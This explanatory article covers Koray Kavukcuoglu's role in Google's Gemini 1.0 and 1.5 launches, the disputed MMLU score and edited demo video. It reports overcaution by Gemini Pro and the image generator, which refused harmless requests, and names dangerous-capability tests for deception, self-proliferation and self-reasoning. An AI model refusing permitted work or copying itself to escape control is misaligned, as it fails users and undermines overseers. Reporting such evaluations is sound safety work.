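# Koray Kavukcuoglu and the launches of Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, 2023–2024

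## Kavukcuoglu's role in the Gemini project

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a computer scientist who has run Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, since August 2026. In 2023 he was one of two program leads of Gemini, the family of large AI models that Google builds into its products. Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 and Gemini 1.5 on 15 February 2024. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, were the public faces of both launches, so Kavukcuoglu's part in them is not immediately clear.

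Gemini models process and generate tokens, small units such as part of a word or image. The context window is the number of tokens a model can process at once. *Gemini*, the technical report that accompanied the launch, gives the context window of Gemini 1.0 as about 32,000 tokens (Gemini Team, 2023). Gemini 1.5 raised it to as many as a million. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of material. Google called Gemini natively multimodal, meaning that its engineers trained it from the start on text, images, audio and video together instead of assembling it from separately trained parts.

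### Career before Gemini

Kavukcuoglu was an aerospace engineer before he turned to computer science. He earned his doctorate at New York University, working under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), according to Albergotti (2025) in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. After working at NEC Laboratories America, he joined DeepMind in 2012, according to T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind*. DeepMind was then an independent British start-up, and Google bought it two years later.

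Kavukcuoglu founded DeepMind's deep learning team, which Google's biographical page, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*, credits with DQN and WaveNet. DQN (Deep Q-Network) learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, using the screen image and the score. WaveNet generated speech as a raw sound wave, one sample at a time. He also worked on language models before Gemini. DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, a large language model, lists him among its last authors, who are usually the senior ones.

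Kavukcuoglu worked closely with DeepMind's code in its early years, according to a story he told in May 2026. While Google was considering buying DeepMind, Jeff Dean, one of Google's earliest engineers, flew to London with colleagues and sat through 13 half-hour talks. Dean wanted to see the substance behind the slides, so he asked for the code, and Kavukcuoglu took him through it file by file. DeepMind had some 55 or 60 people then, and Kavukcuoglu recalled that he reviewed nearly everything they wrote. The story comes from *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, The Transcript Desk's edited transcript of a conversation among Kavukcuoglu, Dean and two other leading Gemini researchers, Oriol Vinyals and Noam Shazeer. The transcript attributes the same joke to Kavukcuoglu in one place and to Vinyals in another, so its attributions need a little care, especially for short remarks.

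By 2022 Kavukcuoglu's management responsibilities extended well beyond a code base. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Koray Kavukcuoglu FREng*, the citation for his fellowship, praises his technical knowledge and the managerial skill needed to run a large research organisation. His Gemini title refers to his managerial skill.

### The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind

Until the spring of 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories: Google Brain, which was part of Google Research in California, and DeepMind, which was based in London and had its own chief executive. Both were working on large language models, with Dean helping to steer PaLM and PaLM 2 at Google Research and Vinyals leading similar efforts at DeepMind.

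Dean thought this was silly, and in the 2026 conversation he recalled making the case in a half-page memo. The two groups were splitting their best ideas between teams that hardly worked together. They were also splitting their computing power, and chips that are training one very large model cannot train another at the same time. Shazeer argued that one big model can do a great many things, and that building it takes more people and machines than any of five small teams would have. Vinyals added that Google already had many machine learning models in its products, and he expected a single model, stronger than their average, to surpass many of them.

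On 20 April 2023, Google merged the laboratories into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge. Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) did not mention a competitor, and told staff that the new unit would combine the talent of both laboratories with Google's computing power, work faster and simplify its decision-making.

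The merger gave Kavukcuoglu considerable authority. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, now reported to him. Kavukcuoglu also led a new Scientific Board, set up to oversee the progress and direction of research across the unit. The board drew its members from both old organisations, so part of his job from the start was to get two research cultures to agree on what to work on.

In 2026, Kavukcuoglu said the merger had been necessary because AI research had changed. Ten years earlier, he said, research was more academic and focused on exploration, and the way a laboratory arranged its teams mattered less. Later projects grew into large operations that needed many researchers on one problem, and running several in parallel stopped making sense. He acknowledged that joining two organisations is never easy. Dean was blunter about the practical difficulties and mentioned the eight-hour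 time difference between London and California.

In a November 2025 podcast, after the release of Gemini 3, Kavukcuoglu was also more open about Google's competitive position than the 2023 announcement had been. According to Longport's *How can Gemini turn the tide?*, he said that the recovery had to start with admitting that Google was behind. Longport's account is second-hand and rather admiring, and the admission was easy to make by then because Google had caught up. Still, the account agrees with what Alba and Love reported on the day of the merger.

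It is harder to establish whether the merger made Gemini arrive sooner. In Google's *Building for our AI future*, Pichai wrote in April 2024 that combining teams with DeepMind had helped speed up the Gemini models. The timing is consistent with this, since Gemini 1.0 appeared less than eight months after the merger. But Vinyals remembers the project starting in early 2023, and Hassabis mentioned months of coordination before the announcement in his message to staff. The teams had probably begun pooling some of their work before the new organisation formally existed.

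### What a program lead did

The Gemini report ends with several pages of names sorted by role, with a short definition of each role. The two program leads, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, were "responsible for the organizational aspects of the Gemini effort". Dean and Vinyals, the overall technical leads, were responsible for the project's technical direction. The leads of sub-teams for areas such as text, vision, audio, data and safety came below these four, and hundreds of contributors came below them.

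The *Gemini* report describes a cross-Google effort, with people from Google DeepMind, Google Research, the cloud business and several other divisions. Getting them to build one thing together took substantial organising, and Kavukcuoglu deserves a share of the credit for that. It is impossible to tell how large a share, because the team declared contributions within each role equal and listed names in random order, so nothing distinguishes his work from Hassabis's. Five other people also co-led a sub-team for operations.

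Judging by the report, credit for Gemini's architecture and the decision to train it on all kinds of data at once belongs first to Dean, Vinyals and the sub-team leads. Dean's recollections support this, since he traced the wish for a single multimodal model to Pathways, an earlier Google project he had helped steer. Kavukcuoglu may also have influenced the design. He had spent a decade in deep learning research and chaired the board that oversaw research direction, so he probably shared his opinions. But the author list doesn't show what those opinions were, and it would be a mistake to credit him with native multimodality because of his job title.

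In 2026 he described his part in Gemini as overseeing its overall direction, its fit with Google's products, user experience and operational efficiency. He left hardware to Dean, models to Shazeer and agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to Vinyals. That sounds like a program lead's job with products added, but it may not describe his role in 2023, since he held two more senior titles in 2026.

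His job title at Google DeepMind at the time of the two launches is uncertain. Tech Newsday's *Google forms new AI research unit, Google DeepMind* (2023) called him DeepMind's VP of Research on the day after the merger. Google's biographical page confirms that he held that post before becoming chief technology officer, but doesn't date the change. The earliest record of the new title is Google's speaker page for its May 2024 developer conference, also called *Koray Kavukcuoglu*. He was therefore promoted between April 2023 and May 2024, a period that includes both launches, so the many later profiles that call him the CTO behind Gemini 1.0 may be wrong about the date.

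### Release and use

A program lead has to consider when a model is ready for the public, and Kavukcuoglu has made two rather different statements about this, four years apart.

In September 2022, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and three other colleagues explained in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* how DeepMind decided to publish AlphaFold, its system for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. An internal committee that included machine learning researchers, ethicists, security experts and engineers met every two weeks to review DeepMind's projects. For AlphaFold, the company also consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

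The consultation changed at least one decision. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the outside experts argued for keeping them, clearly labelled, so that biologists could judge when to trust a structure and when to use another method. The experts also helped persuade DeepMind that AlphaFold would not make it meaningfully easier to do harm with proteins, since many practical obstacles remain. Many of the experts pressed for free and wide access. DeepMind published the code and, with a European public institute, a free database that had grown to more than 200 million structures by the time of the post. The company knew of no misuse at that point. This is DeepMind's account of its own good conduct, but it is specific and acknowledges that outsiders changed the company's plan.

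The Gemini report cites this post as a precedent for its approach to responsible deployment, and two of Kavukcuoglu's co-authors, Dawn Bloxwich and Sasha Brown, appear among Gemini's contributors. The citation makes him a source of the method, but it doesn't show that he designed Gemini's safety process. The precedent was also an easier case. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues noted that protein folding has standard measures of success and clear limits on what the system must do. Gemini would take almost any question from almost anyone, which is too many for a panel of 30 experts to review in advance.

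In a 2026 conversation, Kavukcuoglu emphasized what a laboratory learns after release. The host, Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, asked whether the Gemini team had always meant to use products to improve the model. Kavukcuoglu said this had seemed obvious from the beginning, but that they first needed something people were using. He said a laboratory that builds intelligence in a black box does not find out what its users need, and he considered finding this out part of frontier research, alongside technical progress. Dean agreed and compared it to Search, where Google has long watched users' behaviour to see where the results fall short.

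The two views are compatible, since a company can consult widely before a release and still learn most from what follows, but they favour different timing. A team that believes the important lessons come from users has a reason to release early, and a team that was behind had another. No statement by Kavukcuoglu from 2023 or 2024 has turned up on learning from use or on being behind, so it is unclear how he weighed this in December 2023. He made both remarks in hindsight, the later one on Google's own programme in the week of a product launch.

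### Promotion since the launches

Pichai made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect in June 2025. Albergotti reported from an internal memo that the post was new, came with the rank of senior vice president and put him in charge of coordinating the company's future AI products. He remained chief technology officer of Google DeepMind and began reporting directly to Pichai.

On 5 August 2026 Kavukcuoglu took over daily control of Google DeepMind as senior vice president, without the CEO title, Fortune (2026) reported. Hassabis gave up that title to become the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Pichai's memo to staff, which Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Dean and Vinyals left the same day to start a company,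 according to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. Of the four people who led the 1.0 project, Kavukcuoglu is the only one still running Gemini day to day. In an interview that the Financial Times published on 29 November 2026, he said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress, and that Google would not give up human oversight entirely, as Faisal (2026) reported in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*.

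## The Gemini 1.0 launch and the claim of native multimodality

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra for the hardest tasks, Pro for a wide range of everyday ones, and Nano for phones. Only Pro and Nano were available to the public that day. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, began using a version of Pro in English in more than 170 countries and territories (Pichai and Hassabis, *Introducing Gemini*, 2023). Nano ran only on the Pixel 8 Pro, where it summarised voice recordings and suggested replies in messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Developers and business customers got access to Pro on 13 December.

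Google held Ultra back from the public until February 2024 for more safety checks and fine-tuning, with selected customers, developers and safety experts to try it first. Most of the results that Google advertised at the launch were Ultra's, so hardly anyone outside the company could check them for two months. For that reason, Fortune (2023) judged it too early to draw firm conclusions. Platformer's launch-day newsletter report, *Google unveils Gemini*, described Pro as Google's answer to GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and Ultra as the contender for the top spot. Bard users had access to Pro that day, but not to Ultra, the model that had beaten OpenAI's best-known model, GPT-4, in Google's results.

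Pichai and Hassabis signed the announcement and gave Platformer an interview. Eli Collins, who led Gemini's product team, spoke for the company in Liedtke and O'Brien's (2023) report for the Associated Press. A few days later, Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called the multimodal abilities the most visually stunning part of Gemini. Kavukcuoglu was the project's other program lead, but the announcement includes no statement from him.

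### How native multimodality works

Gemini is a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Google's engineers built Gemini to accept text, images, audio and video in any order within a single sequence, which the *Gemini* report calls interleaved input. A user can supply a photograph, a question about it and then a second photograph, and the model processes all three as one prompt.

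An encoder converts still images, including charts, screenshots and PDF pages, into a form that the network can process alongside text. The model can process an image at higher resolution, which takes more computing power, when a task depends on small details. Video enters the sequence as a series of still frames. In their video tests, the engineers took 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip, so the model received none of the footage between them.

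Gemini 1.0 took in sound as features, which are numerical descriptions of the audio signal, rather than as a written transcript, which would have lost nuances such as tone of voice. The features came from the Universal Speech Model, an earlier Google system for recognising speech. Gemini's audio input therefore apparently relied on a separately developed component, which slightly qualifies the claim that the model was "native" in its multimodality.

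The report also describes how Gemini produces images as well as text. To make a picture, the model generates a series of discrete image tokens from a fixed set, much as words come from a vocabulary, and software then converts the finished series into pixels. Because the same model produces both kinds of token, it can alternate between text and images. In one demonstration, the engineers showed Ultra an example of a yarn cat and a yarn dog in blue and yellow, then gave it pink and green and asked for two new ideas. It proposed a green avocado with a pink seed and a green bunny with pink ears, and generated a picture of each.

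The report's best example of combining several kinds of input is a short exchange about an omelet. The user supplies a photograph of ingredients and asks aloud for the first step, and the model replies in text that the user should crack the eggs into a bowl and whisk them. The user then supplies a second photograph, of the omelet cooking, and asks whether it is ready. The model replies that it is almost ready and can be flipped. The user asks, without a new picture, why it isn't done, and the model replies that the eggs are still runny. After a third photograph, the model tells the user to take the omelet off the heat.

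The model had to connect a spoken question with a visual detail, and the follow-up question with a picture it had received earlier. But the inputs were photographs and recorded questions, so the example doesn't show a model watching someone cook. The engineers chose the example themselves and described the answers as reasonably accurate.

### Google's argument for joint training

In 2023, developers usually built multimodal systems by training separate components and joining them. A speech recogniser might transcribe a spoken question, an image model might describe a photograph, and a language model would work from both texts. Hassabis argued in the announcement that these systems can be good at tasks like describing images but struggle with more conceptual and complex reasoning.

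The technical report gives a more specific reason, which is that information gets lost when one component passes its output to another. A transcript leaves out how something was said. A system that sends a written description to a separate image generator can draw only what the description contains. In the omelet example, if an image model had passed on the words "an omelet in a pan", the language model would not have received the information that the eggs were runny.

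Joint training might produce a model that is mediocre at everything it learns. The Gemini team called this an open question and answered it with benchmark scores. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Ultra scored 59.4% with one attempt per question, against 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. On the same measure, Ultra was well ahead in technology and engineering but behind in business and science.

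Specialised models also outperformed Ultra on some tests. On VQAv2, a test of questions about everyday photographs, Ultra scored 77.8%, while PaLI-X, an earlier Google model given extra training for that test, scored 86.1%. PaLI-X was ahead on science diagrams too, by about two points. The team fairly pointed out that the comparison was unequal because Ultra had no such extra training, but anyone who needed a model for only one of these tasks still had a reason to prefer the specialised one.

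The strong speech results came from Pro, as the team had not yet evaluated Ultra on audio. On FLEURS, a speech recognition test covering 62 languages, Pro got 7.6% of words wrong, compared with 17.6% for OpenAI's Whisper. Part of that gap came from training Pro on the FLEURS training data; without it, Pro's error rate was 15.8%. The lack of audio results for Ultra seems inconsistent with the launch's claim that it set new records on 30 of 32 benchmarks, since the 30 include five speech tests. Ultra's record appears to have been 25 out of 27, based on the report's breakdown.

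The report lacks a controlled comparison. The team did not describe training a model of similar size on similar data by joining separately trained components, so nobody outside Google can tell how much of Gemini's performance came from joint training and how much from scale, data or tuning. The results fit Google's argument, but also the simpler explanation that Ultra was a very large and well-made model.

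### Kavukcuoglu's case for multimodality

No statement by Kavukcuoglu on multimodality from 2023 or 2024 has turned up. He made his case in the May 2026 conversation edited by The Transcript Desk, held as Google launched Gemini Omni, a new family of models that produce video. He was therefore looking back at the original Gemini while promoting its successor.

Google already had Imagen, which turned text into pictures, and Veo, which turned text into video. Kavukcuoglu said the real goal was a model that understands all the modalities of the physical world, including its physics, and combines them with text. He considered text no less important, because it contains a vast amount of high-level information about the world.

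He then explained why such a model should also produce video. Google had presented Omni as a step towards a world model, which Kavukcuoglu defined as one that understands dynamics, physics and visuals and can also simulate them. Simulation helps researchers check whether the model has understood something. For example, if it generates a video of a glass sliding off a table, they can see whether the glass falls. Simulation also lets the model predict how a situation will develop and base its decisions on the result.

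In 2023, Hassabis argued mostly that a jointly trained model makes better sense of its input. In 2026, Kavukcuoglu gave output a larger role, as a check on understanding and an aid to planning. He also hoped that skills would transfer, so that a model with a better understanding of text would model the world better. The transcript follows this with a remark that the team sees it happening each time, but it prints nearly the same sentence under both his name and Vinyals's, so the remark may not be Kavukcuoglu's.

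In the same answer he described the original Gemini as "mostly focused on understanding and text output". This is more modest than the 2023 report, which presented native image output as one of the model's distinctive abilities, but "mostly" allows for some image output. His description matches what people could use at the time. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Bard would expand to other modalities in the near future, so the version of Pro released in December 2023 worked mainly in text. It also matches the evidence in the report, where the team scored Gemini on dozens of tests that required answers in words but gave only selected examples of image generation, such as the yarn animals and an illustrated blog post about a dog in New York.

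Google announced Omni on 19 May 2026. The model can combine text, images, audio and video from a single request into a new video. According to *Google’s Gemini Omni turns images, audio, and text into video* (2026), Google's original goal for Gemini was a single neural network that could generate content in any of those formats, and Omni was a concrete step towards it. Pichai said the new family would be able to "create anything from any input", but it started with video. *Google's Gemini Omni Is the First AI That Creates From Anything* (TechLogStack, 2026) reported that users of the first release could make ten-second clips in the Gemini app and YouTube Shorts.

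Kavukcuoglu attributed the change to joint training, which combined the original Gemini's understanding with Veo's video generation. Google's 2023 objection to joining separately trained parts had applied to Gemini's inputs, while the company kept developing video generation as a separate model. Omni extended joint training to video output about two and a half years after Gemini 1.0 launched.

### The MMLU score

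The launch's main benchmark claim was about MMLU (massive multitask language understanding), a text-only test of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history, law and medicine. Its creators estimated human expert performance at 89.8%. Google announced a score of 90.0% for Ultra and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test.

To get that score, the model answered each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning each time. If enough of the 32 answers agreed, the most common one counted. Otherwise, the system discarded them all and used the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability without writing out any reasoning. The engineers used a set of practice questions to choose the required level of agreement separately for each model. They called the method uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought, after the usual name for written-out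 reasoning, chain-of-thought.

Most published MMLU scores came from a simpler procedure, known as 5-shot. The tester puts five worked examples in the prompt and takes one answer. Under that procedure Ultra was behind GPT-4. The report and its appendix contain four comparisons between the two models:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) |
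| Single most likely answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 reasoned answers, no fallback | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| 32 reasoned answers, with fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

On the day of the launch, the technology executive Bindu Reddy posted the 5-shot figures and argued that Gemini had not really beaten GPT-4, according to *Google Gemini is no match for GPT-4*. *Google’s Multimodal Challenger* called the achievement misleading on the same grounds. The article mistook the 32 sampled answers for 32 worked examples, but its objection still holds. It also criticised Google for comparing an unreleased model with GPT-4 when OpenAI had already released a stronger version, GPT-4 Turbo.

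Google published the 5-shot scores in the report's main table and also ran its own method on GPT-4, so the comparison of 90.0% with 87.3% is fair. But the report's text compares Ultra's 90.04% with a previous record of 86.4%, which GPT-4 had achieved by the simpler procedure. A reader who sees only that comparison will think Ultra led by more than three and a half points. Its lead was under three points when both models used the same method, and GPT-4 scored higher under most other methods.

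The appendix shows that the two models were practically level when each gave a single answer. GPT-4 gained about three points from giving 32 reasoned answers and nothing from the fallback rule, while Ultra gained only one point from the 32 answers and another five from the fallback. Ultra's reasoned and immediate answers must often have been wrong on different questions, and disagreement among the 32 must have been a good sign of which to trust. This is an interesting property of the model, and using it was legitimate research.

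But the claim about human experts depended completely on this one method, which the Gemini team had devised. Ultra passed the experts' 89.8% by a fraction of a point with it, and fell short by almost five points or more with each of the other three. The method also required 32 long answers to every question, which is expensive, whereas a chatbot user normally gets one. The fairest reading is that Ultra had roughly caught up with GPT-4 on this test, nine months after GPT-4's release.

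### An independent test of Gemini Pro

Outsiders could test Pro much sooner than Ultra. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the company BerriAI tested it between 11 and 15 December 2023 and published *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* a few days later. They compared Pro with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. To keep the conditions similar, they sent prompts to all four through LiteLLM, a service that connects to many companies' models. The tasks covered exam questions, reasoning, mathematics, programming, translation and finding things on websites.

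Pro did slightly worse overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo and much worse than GPT-4 Turbo, as AIPressRoom's *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023), a repost of a VentureBeat article, reports. On MMLU, using two styles of prompt, the researchers measured scores of 64.12% and 60.63% for Pro, 67.75% and 70.07% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 80.48% and 78.95% for GPT-4 Turbo. Google itself had reported 5-shot scores of 71.8% for Pro and 70% for GPT-3.5.

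The researchers found some reasons for the difference. When they asked Pro to choose among answers labelled A to D, it picked D too often, which suggested that Google had done little to tune it for multiple-choice questions. It also refused some questions on safety grounds, in subjects such as human sexuality and professional medicine, and the researchers marked each refusal as an error. The scores therefore measured Pro with Google's safety filters in place, and may understate the underlying model's knowledge.

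Gemini Pro beat every GPT model at sorting words and manipulating symbols, and it did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo when answers ran beyond 900 tokens. In translation, it outperformed both GPT models in 8 of 20 languages, although it tended to block responses in about 10 language pairs. It also beat Mixtral on every task. The results broadly supported Platformer's launch-day guess that Pro was in the same class as GPT-3.5, though slightly below it.

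The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* noted that the findings contradicted what Google had presented, and said they showed a need for neutral institutions to run such tests. A Google spokesperson responded to VentureBeat by repeating the report's claims that Pro outperformed GPT-3.5 and that Ultra outperformed every existing model, but did not explain why the independent scores were lower.

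However, the spokesperson quoted a candid passage from the report about how fragile scores are on tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a short text. Ultra's reported score was 87.8%, well below GPT-4's 95.3%. The Gemini team found that a hundred extra training steps on web extracts related to the test's practice questions could raise Ultra's score to 96.0%, in a set-up where GPT-4 scored 92.3%. The engineers left that result out of their main table and called for more robust, standardised tests whose questions have not leaked into the training data.

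## Reactions to Gemini 1.0: the edited video, the safety testing and the image generator

### The "Hands-on with Gemini" video

On launch day Google also released a video called "Hands-on with Gemini", which drew about a million views within a day. In it, a person draws, gestures and moves objects around while talking, and a voice responds almost at once. TechCrunch described scenes in which the voice comments on a squiggle as it turns into a drawing of a duck, then exclaims "What the quack!" at a blue toy duck. Later it follows a ball of paper under shuffled cups, recognises shadow puppets and puts sketches of planets in order. Most viewers would have thought that Gemini could see and hear the person.

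Google's staff filmed the scenes, took still frames from the footage and gave them to Gemini with written prompts. The model had not watched the footage or heard the questions. Chen (2023) showed many of the pictures and prompts in *How it's Made*, a post on Google's developer blog the same day. Google later confirmed the method to reporters. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* reports that the person's lines in the video came from the written prompts.

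In the edited video's rock-paper-scissors scene, a hand silently makes a series of gestures, and the voice quickly responds, "I know what you're doing! You're playing Rock, Paper, Scissors!" According to Chen's post, the team first gave the model a separate photograph of each hand shape. It described the open hand correctly, took the fist for a person knocking on a wooden door, and read the two fingers as the number two. The team then supplied all three photographs at once and asked, "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." With that help, the model named the game. The video omitted the question and the hint, so the model seemed to have worked out the game from movement alone.

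Other scenes involved similar help. For the cup game, the team explained the set-up in writing, gave the ball's starting position and worked through two example swaps. The model then identified a third swap from pictures and correctly tracked the ball. Chen admitted that it sometimes made mistakes when both swapped cups were empty. In another scene, the user puts down a world map and asks for a game idea, and Gemini appears to invent a country-guessing game. As the BBC pointed out, the written prompt had already described that game and included a sample round. The model supplied new clues and judged where a finger was pointing. In the video, the toy duck's squeak seems to help the model work out what the duck is made of, but the model received the squeak as a written description.

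Google had disclosed part of this. *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry* (Mon, 2024) recounts that the video opened with the notice "Sequences shortened throughout" and that its description, below the "more" button, mentioned reduced delays. To learn about the stills and written prompts, viewers had to follow a link in the description to the developer post.

### Google's defence of the video

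Parmy Olson of Bloomberg first reported the discrepancy. TechCrunch then called the video fake, and kept the word after a Google spokesperson asked for a change. Its writer accepted that Gemini had produced the answers, but objected that Google had misled viewers about the model's speed, its accuracy and how people would interact with it. Google also hadn't told viewers which size of Gemini they were seeing. The writer thought nobody would have minded if the video had opened with a label calling the scenes stylised.

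One Google employee said the video gave an unrealistic picture of how easy it was to get impressive results, and others shared jokes about it, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023), which drew on reports by Bloomberg and The Information.

Google replied that the content was genuine. Hsiao, who ran Bard, told a conference on 11 December that the video was "completely real", apart from cuts for brevity, as Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. Vinyals wrote on X that all the user prompts and outputs were real but shortened. He added that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like", and that the team had made it to inspire developers. No comment by Kavukcuoglu on the video has been found.

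Vinyals also posted a clip of the model at work. It received a still image and a line of text, and took about four to five seconds to reply in writing, according to Android Authority's *Google's Gemini AI is impressive, but that viral demo isn't completely real* (2023). The clip partly answered the criticism that the video had left out a hint. In the developer post, the prompt for the planets scene told the model to consider the distance from the sun. In the clip, the model got the order right without that hint, although its opening instructions described it as an expert on planets and told it to pay attention to the sequence of objects.

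His defence is stronger on the outputs than on the prompts. Removing "Hint: it's a game" shortens a prompt, but it also hides help that the model received. Google said it had only shortened the outputs, but the rock-paper-scissors line in the video is longer than the one in Chen's post. The team may have used a different run for the video.

The prompts and replies behind the video do show that Gemini could combine several pictures with written instructions, pick up the rules of a game from an example or two, and apply them to a case it hadn't seen. But GPT-4 could already do similar things with images, as the BBC and The Decoder noted, so the video was weak evidence for Google's argument that joint training made Gemini better. It was no evidence about live video or speech. The omelet exchange in the technical report was a duller but more honest demonstration, because the report presented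 its photographs as photographs.

In 2024, the National Advertising Division, a US industry body that monitors advertising, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video, and how fast. Google agreed to unlist the video, removing it from search results, and to keep it off other channels. People can still watch it alongside the post that explains how Google made it. The division did not rule on whether the claims were misleading, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024).

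### Safety testing of the 1.0 models

Collins said at the launch that Gemini had gone through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model. One test used more than 100,000 problematic prompts collected by the Allen Institute for AI, according to Popular Science's *Google announces Gemini, its ‘multimodal’ answer to ChatGPT*.

The *Gemini* report describes the wider process, for which the AlphaFold release was a precedent. The team first assessed the models' possible benefits and harms, covering factual accuracy, child safety, harmful content, cybersecurity, biological risks, and representation and inclusivity. It then wrote model policies on subjects such as hate speech, harassment and fairness, which it used to guide development and help judge whether a model was ready to launch.

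Several groups then tested the models against these standards. The developers ran evaluations throughout training and used the results to improve the models. A group outside the development team ran separate assurance evaluations, usually at the end of a milestone or training run. It kept its test questions from the developers and shared only general findings, which made it harder for them to train a model to pass the tests without making it safer. Organisations outside Google designed and ran their own tests, and specialist teams inside the company attacked the models to find new weaknesses. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a multidisciplinary body within Google DeepMind, reviewed the work and set targets in areas such as child safety.

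To make the models' written answers safer, the engineers listed about 20 types of harm and collected prompts likely to produce them. They studied the model's responses and trained it on better ones. As part of this method, one model revised responses according to written principles drawn from Google's content policies. The team reported that it fixed most of the harmful text it had found in Pro, with no noticeable loss of helpfulness, but gave no figures.

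It did give figures for factual accuracy. Extra training cut the share of Pro's answers that contained errors from 7.9% to 3.4% on a set of factual questions. On questions that Pro could not properly answer, such as those with a false premise, the share of responses that acknowledged the problem rose from 0% to about 69%.

The report left out the results of the external tests and of the tests for dangerous capabilities, which covered persuasion, cybersecurity and possible biological hazards. The team promised more detail in a later report and an update before Ultra became generally available, but Bard users already had Pro. The delay probably added little danger, because Pro was roughly as capable as GPT-3.5, which the public had been using for a year. Still, outsiders had to rely on Google's assurance that Pro was safe.

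Google DeepMind published a fuller account of its dangerous-capability tests in March 2024, about a month after Ultra's release. For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, its researchers tried out new tests on the Gemini 1.0 models in four areas:

- persuasion and deception, where people chatted with a model that had been told, for example, to get them to click on a link
- cybersecurity, including puzzles in which the model had to break into a practice system
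- self-proliferation, meaning the ability to obtain resources such as money and computing power and to copy itself to other machines
- self-reasoning, meaning the ability to reason about itself and change its own set-up

The researchers found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities, but they flagged early warning signs.

### The failure of the image generator

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot, which it renamed from Bard to Gemini that month. Users soon found that the generator produced images of black American Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, and often refused to depict white people. Conservative commentators and others accused Google of bias against white people, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024).

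Google stopped the chatbot from generating pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) apologised and explained what had happened. He wrote that the company had tuned the feature to avoid known problems with image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures, and had wanted it to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, may want to see people of more than one ethnicity.

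Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people, but the tuning did not allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong, such as those with a particular historical setting. The model also became much more cautious over time than Google had intended, and began refusing harmless requests that it treated as sensitive.

The chatbot's first image generator made the pictures with a version of Imagen 2, a separate image model, so the failure was not a test of Gemini's native image output, which Google had demonstrated in December but not released. Chen had stressed at the time that native output was fundamentally unlike passing an instruction to a separate image model. Native output might have avoided the problem, or it might have had a similar one, since Google could have tuned it in the same way.

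Some of the chatbot's written answers, which did not come from Imagen 2, also caused offence. When one user asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, the chatbot replied that it was difficult to say definitively.

Pichai wrote to staff on 27 February that some of the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. He hoped to relaunch the generation of pictures of people within weeks, but Google didn't begin restoring it until late August 2024, using the newer Imagen 3 and starting with paying subscribers in English.

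### What the safety process missed

The *Gemini* report listed representation among the areas for impact assessment, and the model policies covered fairness and inclusion. Raghavan's explanation suggests that Google tried to prevent images with too little variety but failed to test for variety where it didn't belong. A generator can pass a test that checks whether "a person walking a dog" produces a variety of people and still fail badly on a request for a pope or a German soldier of the 1940s. To catch such failures, testers needed to include requests that called for a specific kind of person and to count the harmless requests that the system refused.

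In December, Gemini Pro had already given a public sign of excessive caution by refusing some of the Carnegie Mellon researchers' exam questions. Pro was a different model from the image generator and did a different job, but its refusals showed that Google's safety measures could block reasonable requests.

The process described in the report also mainly covered the Gemini models, while the image generator was a product feature built on another model. Google reviewed finished products separately and most likely missed the fault there. Pichai's promises of new product guidelines and a better launch process suggest this. Timing may have mattered too, because if the system became more cautious after its main evaluations, tests at the end of each milestone would have come too early to catch the change.

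### Effects on Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu

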